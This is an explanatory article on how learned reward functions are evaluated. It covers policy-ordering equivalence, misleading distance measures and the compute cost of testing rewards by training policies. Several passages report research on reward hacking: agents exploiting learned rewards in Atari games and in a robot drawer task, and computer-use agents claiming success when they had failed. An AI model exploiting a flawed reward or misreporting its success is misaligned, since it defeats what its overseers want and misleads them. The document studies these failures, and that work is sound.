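# Evaluating reward learning algorithms: the cost of testing by training policies, and what theoretical guarantees could replace

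## Reward learning, regret and when two rewards are equivalent

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers from human data what a system should achieve and expresses it as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does. A second algorithm then trains the system to maximize that reward. Researchers adopted this method because the right reward function is often too hard to write by hand. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a robot that must insert a peg using only camera pixels. Even for this task, engineers usually have to learn the reward. Tasks that involve people are harder still, since users may not be able to say what they value even when asked.

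It is hard to judge whether a learned reward is good, because two rewards can lead to identical behaviour even when their values differ widely, and to opposite behaviour even when their values agree to within a few thousandths. Defining when this happens takes a little formalism.

### Policies, returns and regret

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ once the agent has taken action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that gives a number to each transition, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. A policy in operation produces an endless trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that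 trajectory is the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. Every reward function therefore puts all policies in an order, from best to worst, with ties allowed.

In a world with only two states, x and y, an agent has two actions. "Stay" always keeps it where it is, and "go" always moves it to the other state. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that ends in y and 0 for each step that ends in x. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent starts in x or y with equal probability. The best policy gets to y and stays there, earning 1 at every step and a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from either start. The worst gets to x and stays there, for a return of 0. The policy "always go" alternates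 between the two states. From x it earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a return of about 5.26. From y it earns the same sequence one step later, a return of about 4.74. Its average return over the two starts is exactly 5.

Regret is the return that one loses by using one policy instead of a better one, so "always go" has a regret of 5 against the best policy. Whether 5 is a lot depends on the units. If the designers had paid 100 for each arrival in y, the regret would be 500 and the behaviour no worse. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore measure regret against the gap between the highest and the lowest value that any policy can reach. This normalised regret runs from 0 to 1 when the comparison is with the best policy, and for "always go" it is 5/10 = 0.5. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step also earns 5 in this world, so a normalised regret of 0.5 is here no better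 than chance. (If all policies earn the same, the gap is zero and there is nothing to lose.)

Reward learning involves two reward functions. The true reward expresses what the designers or users want, and the learned reward is the algorithm's estimate of it. Training uses the learned reward, but the regret that matters is measured with the true reward.

### Two sources of data

One way to learn a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers it from demonstrations. IRL needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but makes them less likely the more expected return they lose. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return still attainable after that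 action and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that real human behaviour relates to human preferences in far more complicated ways, so any such model will be wrong to some degree.

Even a correct model leaves the reward ambiguous. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world goes from x to y and stays there. That is optimal whether each arrival in y is worth 1 or 100. It is also optimal if only the steps spent staying in y are worth anything, or if every reward is zero, since all behavior is then optimal. Some algorithms keep a probability distribution over the candidate rewards (Bayesian IRL), while others add a rule that picks one.

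The other main source is preference comparisons. A person picks the better of two trajectories, and the algorithm searches for a reward function under which the preferred trajectories tend to earn the higher return. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers apply to language models, works this way. In RLHF, the learned reward is called a reward model, and it assigns a number to each response. Gleave and colleagues also mention a hybrid method that learns from a ranked set of demonstrations.

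### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

A learned reward should rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Requiring the two to be equal would be unreasonable, because the data never determine a unique reward function. If the rankings match, any policy that is optimal under the learned reward is also optimal under the true one, and so has zero regret.

Some changes to a reward preserve the order of policies by expected return. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by that constant.

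Potential shaping is less obvious. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on anything the agent does. Skalse's doctoral thesis (2025), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as the earlier paper, states formally that shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, whatever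 the transition probabilities are.

In the two-state world, suppose x has a potential of 0 and y has a potential of 10. The shaped reward is 10 for moving from x to y, −10 for moving back and 0 for staying put. Every policy's value falls by exactly 5, even though the reward looks like it describes a different task. The best policy now has a value of 5, the worst −5 and "always go" 0, so the normalised regret of "always go" is still 0.5. Adding a constant to all rewards is a special case of shaping. For example, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to every reward in this world and 10 to every return. Shaping shifts the returns of any two complete trajectories from the same starting state by the same amount, so a person's choice between them carries no information about the potential Φ.

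The last kind of change is S′-redistribution, named after the symbol for the next state. It alters the rewards for the various outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose "go" in x reaches y with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips, leaving the agent in x. Under the original reward, the average reward for "go" in x is 0.8. A different reward, the slip reward, gives 0 for reaching y this way and 4 for each slip. The average is still 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so no policy's value changes, even though the action is now rewarded only when it fails. S′-redistribution also permits any change to the reward of a transition that never happens. In the version of the world where "go" is reliable, half of the eight conceivable transitions never happen, such as "staying" in x and arriving in y.

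### The theorem on equal orderings

These are the only changes that preserve the order of all policies. Skalse and Abate state the result for finite sets of states and actions, with every state reachable. For given transition probabilities and a given discount, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The distribution over starting states makes no difference, as long as every state remains reachable.

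Skalse's proof uses a policy's occupancy measure, which lists how often, with discounting, the policy makes each transition. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition, so value is a linear function of the occupancy measure. The set of all policies' occupancy measures contains an open region of an affine space, meaning that from any point in the region one can move slightly in every direction within that space. Two linear functions can order all the points of such a region the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, J₁ = aJ₂ + b. Scaling the reward accounts for a, and shaping accounts for b. The only remaining differences are between rewards that give every policy exactly the same value, and a dimension count shows that shaping and redistribution cover all of these.

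A reward for the two-state world is a list of eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. By Skalse's formula, shaping and redistribution together account for six of the eight dimensions, and changes along those six don't affect how policies are ranked. In the remaining two dimensions, scaling changes only the reward's length, which doesn't affect the ranking either. A single angle in a plane therefore determines how a reward ranks policies, unless the reward gives all policies the same value.

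The restriction to a given environment is essential. Once "go" is reliable again, the slip reward is no longer equivalent to the original. It values "always go" at 0 and "always stay" at 5, while the original values both at 5. The list of permitted changes also differs if two rewards must order policies the same way in every environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give an example with two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state. One reward assigns 1 and a small positive number to two of the action's outcomes, and the other swaps these values. Whatever the transition probabilities, a policy can increase its total under either reward only by taking that action in that state more often. Both rewards therefore order policies the same way in every environment, although neither scaling nor shaping turns one into the other. In any single environment, a scaling and a redistribution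 do so, but the amounts depend on the environment.

Requiring two rewards to rank all policies in the same order is also stricter than requiring them to have the same optimal policies. In the reliable world, going to y and staying there is still the best policy under the slip reward, but the order of the worse policies has changed. This matters because training seldom reaches the exact optimum, and a reward that misorders mediocre policies can lead an imperfect training run to a worse one.

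Skalse calls two rewards unhackable with respect to each other if no change of policy ever raises one while lowering the other. Skalse proves that this standard is hardly looser than requiring the rewards to order policies identically, since the only other pairs that meet it are those in which one reward gives all policies the same value. So if a learned reward and the true reward each distinguish between some policies, and they differ by more than the permitted changes, some change of policy will raise the learned reward and lower the true one. How much it lowers the true reward remains open, and answering that requires a measure of how far apart two rewards are.

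### Why plain numerical distance misleads

Skalse and Abate reject L2 distance, which treats each reward as a list of numbers and takes the straight-line distance between the lists, as a measure of how much two rewards differ. They give two examples. A reward R and a large multiple of it order policies the same way but can be arbitrarily far apart. A tiny multiple of R can be arbitrarily close to the negative of that multiple, even though the two order policies in opposite ways. In the two-state world, R and 100R are 198 apart, while 0.001R and −0.001R are 0.004 apart.

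The table compares the rewards from this section to show the failure more clearly. The entries are policy values in the reliable world, except in the last row, which gives each reward's distance from R over all eight conceivable transitions.

| Policy | R | 100R | R shaped (potential 10 at y) | Slip reward | −0.001R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get to y and remain | 10 | 1000 | 5 | 9.5 | −0.01 |
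| Always stay | 5 | 500 | 0 | 5 | −0.005 |
| Always go | 5 | 500 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Get to x and remain | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 distance from R | 0 | 198 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Of the four candidates, the two that are equivalent to the true reward R are numerically farthest from it. The slip reward, which gets the best policy right but part of the order wrong, is nearer. The nearest is the reward that would lead a perfectly trained agent to the worst possible behaviour, with a normalised regret of 1, so someone choosing by numerical closeness would pick it.

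A better distance between rewards would first have to remove the differences that do not matter, and several researchers have built distances that do this. In practice, people more often use one of two other checks. They measure the learned reward's error on held-out data, or they train a policy on the learned reward and see what the policy does. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues find the first check unsatisfactory because it gives assurance only about the kind of data in the test, and the second partly because it takes so many resources. The second check has another drawback where a bad policy could do damage, because doing the check means producing that policy. This raises the question of how to know that a learned reward is safe to optimise without optimising it.

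## What it costs to test a reward by training a policy

Most researchers avoid that question by training a policy where a failure does little harm. Gleave and colleagues call this way of testing a reward the rollout method (a rollout is a sample of a policy's behaviour) and find it in the earliest work on IRL. A single test can take few resources, but the total grows because a careful tester has to repeat it many times and because people now want to test large systems.

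### The procedure

Testing a reward learning algorithm requires data for it to learn from. In a benchmark, the researchers know the true reward, so a program can provide this data in place of a human. Gleave and colleagues, for example, trained nine expert policies on the true reward, kept the best one and recorded 100,000 time steps of its behaviour as demonstrations. For the algorithms that learn from labels, they used the true reward to generate labels covering 5 million time steps for preference comparisons and 10 million for direct regression on reward values. Human annotators could hardly label that much, so outside a benchmark the data are scarcer and take people's time to produce.

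The reward learning algorithm then fits a reward to the data, and the tester freezes that reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy from scratch on the frozen reward. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy through many small updates, each based on fresh samples of the policy's behaviour.

Training a new policy from scratch matters because some algorithms produce a policy along with the reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) trains a reward to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, while training the policy to maximise that reward. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. Returns there are negative, and policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19. The policy that one version of AIRL trained alongside its reward did nearly as well, at −5.43,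 but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3. Evaluating only the original policy would have missed how poorly the reward worked for training new policies.

Finally, the tester samples rollouts from the new policy and scores them. In a benchmark, the score is the average true return. To compute regret, the tester also needs a good policy for comparison, which usually means another set of training runs on the true reward. If nobody can write down the true reward, human judges have to evaluate the behaviour.

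### The bill as a product

A test of one reward with one policy says little about a reward learning algorithm. The algorithm may have had a lucky dataset or an easy environment. A full comparison therefore costs

algorithms × datasets × reward seeds × environments × policy seeds × cost of one run.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The reward seed determines the random choices in fitting the reward, such as the network's initial weights, and the policy seed determines those in training the policy. Testing four algorithms on three datasets, with five reward seeds, two environments and five policy seeds, takes 600 policy training runs, even though none of these numbers is large by itself.

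Published tests usually use only one value for some factors. In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues evaluated one finished reward from each of four algorithms, plus the true reward for comparison and a reward they wrote to fool evaluation methods. They trained nine policies on each of these six rewards in each of two mazes. Even without varying the datasets or reward seeds, this took 108 runs of a million time steps each.

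Environments are easy to add, and their number quickly becomes the largest factor in the compute required. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 decision-making tasks, reports about 4 GPU-hours of PPO training per task (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) and about 150 in total. Those agents learned from the benchmark's own rewards. Comparing four learned rewards on the same tasks, with nine policy seeds per reward, would take around 5,400 GPU-hours.

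### Why seeds multiply

Two policies trained on the same reward in the same environment can behave differently because chance affects their starting weights and what they try. In PointMaze, policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19, those trained on the regression reward −5.47, and those trained on the preference reward −5.57. With nine seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true-reward average extends to −4.46, 0.73 above the average. The true-reward and regression-reward averages differ by only 0.28, much less than that margin, so it is unclear from these runs which of the two rewards trains better policies.

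More seeds would help, but slowly, because the width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Narrowing 0.73 to 0.28 would take about 9 × (0.73/0.28)² ≈ 61 seeds, and the average for the regression reward would need a similar number. Large differences take far fewer seeds to detect. The two AIRL rewards, at −27.3 and −30.7, can be distinguished from the rest without more seeds. The number of seeds a test needs therefore depends on how close the candidates are, and they get closer as algorithms improve.

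The learned reward can also vary with the random seed. Gleave and colleagues found AIRL so variable that they trained it with five seeds and kept the result with the highest true return. They didn't have to train policies on the other four rewards, but this selection favors AIRL, as they acknowledge. A user who runs the algorithm once, without a true reward to choose by, should expect a worse result.

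A short calculation shows why policy seeds cannot make up for missing reward seeds. Suppose a tester fits m rewards with different seeds and trains n policies on each. Let σ_r² be the variance in quality between the rewards and σ_p² the variance between policies trained on the same reward. The average score of the algorithm then has variance

σ_r²/m + σ_p²/(mn).

n appears only in the second term. If both variances equal 1 and the budget allows 25 runs, one reward with 25 policies gives a variance of 1.04, five rewards with five policies each give 0.24, and 25 rewards with one policy each give 0.08. For ranking algorithms, the last design is the best use of the money, provided that fitting a reward is cheap. But with only one policy per reward, a bad score could come from a bad reward or from an unlucky training run. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular reward is fit for use has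 to train several policies on it, so the number of runs is again the number of rewards times the number of policies per reward.

### A small case, timed

Gleave and colleagues timed three methods that compare rewards without training a policy. They used PointMass, a very simple continuous control task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. They compared each of five hand-written rewards with itself and the other four, making 25 comparisons, on a desktop computer with a 12-core processor. Their main method, EPIC, removes potential shaping from two rewards and correlates what remains. Of the two simpler methods, ERC correlates the returns that two rewards give to whole episodes, and NPEC uses gradient descent to search for the equivalent version of one reward that is closest to the other.

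| Method | Time | Seeds | Environment steps | Reward queries | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick | 17 s | 3 | 8,192 | 16.7 million | 0.023 |
| EPIC, precise | 6,738 s | 30 | 65,536 | 1.07 billion | 0.006 |
| ERC | 1,376 s | – | 6.55 million | 6.55 million | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 29,769 s | 3 | 75 million | 75 million | 0.316 |
| PPO training | 14,745 s | 3 | 15 million | 15 million | – |

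The PPO figures in the table above are based on 15 training runs, with three seeds for each of five rewards. The researchers timed one policy, which took 983 seconds (16 minutes and 23 seconds) to train for a million steps, so 15 runs would take 14,745 seconds, or a little over four hours. The paper, however, lists 75 million environment steps, which would correspond to 75 runs and more than 20 hours. Fifteen runs are enough because a tester can score each trained policy under all five rewards without retraining it for each comparison.

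The quick version of EPIC is about 870 times faster than training the policies, while the precise version is only about twice as fast. The saving therefore depends on how much precision the tester needs. EPIC distances run from 0 to 1, so the quick version's interval of 0.023 is narrow enough to separate rewards that differ substantially. Confirming that two rewards are equivalent is harder, and in that case the precise version put the distance below 0.001. A method that skips policy training can still be slower than training. NPEC took twice as long, and its widest interval covers nearly a third of the scale.

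The precise version of EPIC also used about 230 times fewer environment steps than the PPO runs. Running time doesn't reflect this difference, but it matters outside simulation. Simulating a step in PointMass takes very little compute, whereas a real robot that acts ten times a second would need 28 hours for a single run of a million steps, and less than two hours for all the steps that precise EPIC requires.

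EPIC needs more reward queries than training a policy does, because it averages each reward over a large sample of alternative transitions. The number of queries is the product of two sample sizes, which is 4,096 squared for the quick version and 32,768 squared for the precise one. These products appear to cover a single pass with one reward and one seed, and if so, the true totals are higher. The extra queries hardly matter when the rewards are hand-written formulas on a line, but each query takes significant computation when the reward is a large neural network.

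### What a run costs with language models

Training a policy by RLHF is more demanding than training one in PointMass in almost every respect. In the PPO version described in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a separate value model estimates how much better each response is than expected. PPO then updates the policy several times on the same batch, while a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference policy. The survey rates this training procedure as the most complex of the standard alignment methods.

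*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the resources such experiments use. It studies whether the effect of changing a reward model can be predicted without training a policy, but checking the predictions required training. The main experiment combined each of nine reward models with each of six starting policies, using one policy seed per combination, for a total of 54 runs. These used about 770 GPU-hours, or about 14 per run. Each run used four A100 GPUs, so it took between three and four hours.

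The paper's training runs were close to the minimum size for RLHF. The policy had 1.7 billion parameters, responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and each run lasted 200 steps, starting from a policy that had already been through hundreds of steps of RL. The algorithm was RLOO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt and so needs no value model. Even so, the runs took about 2,950 GPU-hours, including replications and follow-up experiments, while all the scoring, sampling and reward-model training together took fewer than 100.

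Judging by the same experiment, a language-model team could save little by using EPIC's sampling scheme unchanged. A training run of 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, requires 102,400 scores from the reward model that the policy optimises. One quick EPIC pass at the PointMass settings would require 16.7 million, about 160 times as many, and a precise pass about 10,000 times as many. A distance for reward models must work with far smaller samples or it loses its advantage. Each query is also starting to take more compute. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, points out that in complex reasoning tasks a reward model may generate hundreds or even thousands of tokens before judging a response, so scoring alone can become a bottleneck.

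Among the projects in that survey that report the figures, training a reward model took from a few GPU-hours to several thousand, and building the dataset took from several hours to weeks. At the upper end, each extra reward seed also takes a lot of compute, which makes the design with 25 rewards and one policy each much less attractive.

Published figures for larger policies are harder to find, and most come from reinforcement learning with other kinds of reward. They still give a fair idea of the compute needed, because the policy has to generate text and learn from it no matter what produces the score. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours on newer H200 processors for one run of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Testing each variation of the method took another run of about the same size.

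In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), 300 steps of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model took 76.4 hours and 1,223 GPU-hours. The reward came from checking answers automatically, so a learned reward model would have required more compute, though perhaps not much more. Generating responses took 87% of the time. Responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and the other processors had to wait for them. Across the project's two model sizes, this form of reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined.

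*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that RLHF on a model with 70 billion parameters would cost $9,600. The estimate assumes 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each on 64 A100 GPUs, which takes 125 hours, or 8,000 GPU-hours, at $1.20 per GPU-hour. This is a textbook example, not the record of an actual run, and the price is a discounted rate for capacity that the provider may withdraw at any time.

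The next table applies these figures to the 600-run comparison above. The processors and tasks differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Training run | One run | 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| PointMass, PPO (Gleave and colleagues) | 16 min 23 s on a desktop computer | 6.8 days |
| One decision task, PPO (*Agentick*) | 4 GPU-hours | 2,400 GPU-hours |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 200 steps (Wang and colleagues) | 14 GPU-hours | 8,600 GPU-hours |
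| 7–8 billion parameters (*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*) | 240–288 GPU-hours | 144,000–173,000 GPU-hours |
| 30 billion parameters, 300 steps (*CantoneseLLM v2*) | 1,223 GPU-hours | 734,000 GPU-hours |
| 70 billion parameters, 10,000 steps (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, estimate) | 8,000 GPU-hours | 4.8 million GPU-hours |

At the textbook example's price, the last row costs $5.8 million. A large laboratory could pay that, but probably not every time someone adjusts a reward model. A university group could not afford even the fourth row.

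The product also leaves out failed and discarded runs. In the *CantoneseLLM v2* project, failed attempts used another 775 GPU-hours, which increased the compute for the reinforcement stage by almost half. Wang and colleagues estimate that their whole project used about 3,450 GPU-hours, several hundred more than the reported experiments needed, because of preliminary, failed and discarded runs. They discarded one batch of measurements because they had sampled the responses without the usual chat formatting. Anyone planning a rollout test should expect something similar.

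### Where testers economise

Wang and colleagues write that a typical run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so teams test most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. Short runs are risky. In the paper's main experiment, the ranking of reward models on one measure of harm at about step 25 had largely reversed by step 200. Using fewer starting policies is also risky because results can vary between them. The rank correlation between an early forecast of response quality and the observed quality was 0.89 for two of the six starting policies but only 0.43 for another.

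*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using a policy with 8 billion parameters to find faults in a reward, at about $200 a run, before moving to one with 70 billion. This is sensible for catching gross errors, but it assumes that the larger policy won't exploit the reward in ways the smaller one didn't.

Another way to reduce computation is to skip training and use the reward model to select among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy writes N responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest learned reward becomes the answer. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models this way. They generated 16 responses per prompt once and reused them for every reward model, so each additional model required only scoring. They tested only 17 by training with PPO because, they say, a reward model is complicated to use in training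 if it splits text into tokens differently from the policy. Each of those 17 also took more work, since the researchers tried a variety of training settings, reported the best intermediate checkpoint and repeated some of the runs with a weaker KL penalty. The number of settings tried therefore also multiplies the amount of training, but testers rarely count it.

### The cost of human judges

When no true reward is available, people have to score the behaviour, and for long tasks this can take more effort than any earlier step. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers and phones, some up to 100 steps long, and had people judge whether each agent had done what it was told to do. Three annotators read every recording in full, including all screenshots. Where they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the case together. Including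 a further check of the hardest cases, the process took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each recording in the final set.

Applying the same procedure to only 20 recordings from each of the 600 policies above would take about 9,400 hours, close to five years of full-time work. A looser procedure would be faster, but the annotators needed to be careful because an agent often claims success when it has failed, and they had to go through the record to notice.

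Automatic judges make the same mistake far more often. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges. On the 284 hardest recordings, the best model was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%, barely above chance. The judges accepted failed runs much more often than they rejected successful ones. In a rollout test, that bias would favour the rewards whose policies look most successful, even if they fail. The more accurate judges were also too expensive to use at scale, although a smaller model that Sun and colleagues trained came close to their accuracy at between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the cost.

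### Risk as a cost

Training a policy to test a reward can also be dangerous. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) names healthcare and autonomous vehicles as settings where learning a policy may be unacceptable on safety grounds, however much computing power is available. The paper does not try to measure the danger, which arises because a reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions earn reward by trying them. If it learns on patients or in traffic, it will try harmful treatments and manoeuvres before it learns to avoid them, even with a perfect reward, and it may learn to prefer them if the reward is bad. The same applies to an agent with access to live computer systems, where a wrong command can delete files or send messages that cannot be recalled.

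Testers therefore use simulators, which also cost money. For their recordings, Sun and colleagues set up Windows and Ubuntu machines with dozens of applications and realistic files, an Android emulator with invented personal data, and local copies of several websites that require a login. Their other web tasks still ran on live sites, because no stored copy was realistic enough. A simulated patient or city street is much harder to build than a copy of a website, and a policy that does well in a simulator has only been shown to work in that simulator.

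## What a policy test leaves undecided

The rollout method requires training a policy, but it has advantages that any replacement has to match. It measures how a trained system behaves, which is what people care about. It also includes the optimiser that the designers will use, so a correct reward fails the test if it is too hard to train on, and a flawed one passes if the policy never finds the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with imperfect automatic checks, mentions that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a reward even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The tester also needs no theory of the environment, such as its transition probabilities, and doesn't have to choose which transitions to compare, because the policy's behaviour selects them.

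A failed test can also show what to repair. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written reward and collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. They use these preferences to correct the reward, then repeat the process. This took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

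The difficulty is in what the score allows a tester to conclude about the reward.

### When training fails on a good reward

A policy may score badly because the reward was bad or because the training was. Gleave and colleagues call the result a false negative when the reward matches what users want but the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to maximise it.

The two-state world shows how this can happen. Shaping the original reward with a potential of −10 at y gives a reward of −8 for moving from x to y, 2 for staying in y, 10 for leaving y and 0 for staying in x. The shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the original does. A learner that looks only at the next reward would find the best policy under the original reward, but under the shaped one it will leave y at once and never return, which is the worst policy. Real algorithms look further ahead, but the further they have to look,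 the more experience they need.

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in simulated robots learning to move. For each reward learned by IRL, they searched for a potential that would make the reward easier to train on. New policies trained on the shaped rewards did markedly better than those trained on the unshaped ones, and in two of the tasks, Hopper and Humanoid, they matched or exceeded the expert. Someone who tested only the unshaped reward would have mistaken a failure of training for a fault in the reward. But the search tried 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, which took 19,200 shortened training runs per task.

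A tester can partly distinguish a bad reward from a failed optimiser by recording the learned return as well as the true one. If the learned return climbs while the true return falls, the reward is wrong. If both stay low, the optimiser has probably failed, but the tester can hardly be sure without knowing how high the learned return could have gone. The obvious way to find out is to train again with a different algorithm or for longer.

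A bad score has more possible causes when the reward is learned from human data. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) list four. The reward model may not fit the data, the agent may not maximise the learned reward, the annotators may mislabel clips, or they may want something other than a high game score. To separate these causes, they had to compare rewards learned from human and synthetic labels and run further experiments with deliberate labelling errors.

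### When good behaviour hides a bad reward

Gleave and colleagues also describe the opposite error, the false positive. Suppose users prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A well-trained agent goes to A, so the learned reward passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the outcome users like least.

The test checked only which outcome came first. With five outcomes, 24 of the 120 possible orders put the right one first, and 23 of those rank the other four incorrectly. To check the whole order, a tester would have to block the best outcome and train again, then block the next best, and so on through four environments. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids policy tests partly for this reason and instead compares how two rewards rank a large set of trajectories.

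A second environment helps only if it exposes the error. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) studied a gridworld that gives a reward of 1 when the agent covers a goal block. The learned reward function instead gave about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When the agent stands on the only goal, it hides the goal, so the two rules give the same reward. The researchers confirmed the error by editing the images to remove every goal, and the learned function still gave the reward.

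Policies trained on this reward nevertheless earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. This held even in a second world with two goals, where the learned reward's outputs were quite different. Michaud and colleagues point out that adding an object that destroys all the goals would expose the fault, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it. They did not build that world, and a tester would have little reason to build it without already understanding the reward. The two-goal result also supports policy tests, because someone who inspected only the outputs would have rejected a reward that still trained good policies.

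A policy test can also miss a fault that appears in the test environment if the score doesn't measure it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer using Robometer, a learned reward that scores camera images against an instruction. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. The success rates under the two rewards differed by only 3.7 points, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero, so a tester who counted only successes could easily have passed Robometer. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong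 drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

Luo and colleagues trace this to the robot's other failures, most of which achieve little and score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, and Robometer gave it an average score of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for a success and far above the overall average of 0.32. Training therefore turned low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

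With language models, the starting policy can make even a worthless reward look good. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer set of problems.

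Researchers disagree about why. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems and that much of its apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format. Others point to a bias in the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing habits, or to stronger models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. In its experiment, an OLMo-2 model received random tokens in place of problems, along with random rewards, and the outcome depended sharply on whether a mathematical instruction accompanied the tokens. Whichever explanation is right, a tester should include a random reward as a control and use more than one starting model.

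### Rewards that fail a second policy

Many published evaluations score only the policy the algorithm trained along with the reward. This score was misleading for AIRL in PointMaze, and learning from preferences has the same problem.

Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their best runs on nine Atari games and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although they had a finished reward from the start. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because they found ways to raise the learned reward that lowered the game score. The original agents could have found these too, but annotators were still labelling their behaviour and could correct the reward.

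*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) studies these failures more systematically. It calls the policy trained alongside the reward the "sampler", because that policy supplies the trajectories for comparison, and it calls the new policy the "relearner". A program generated the preferences from the true reward.

One set of experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends on its speed and effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Training the sampler longer improved its performance but made the relearners worse. Choosing a setting by the sampler's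 score would therefore have selected the one whose rewards were worst for training new policies.

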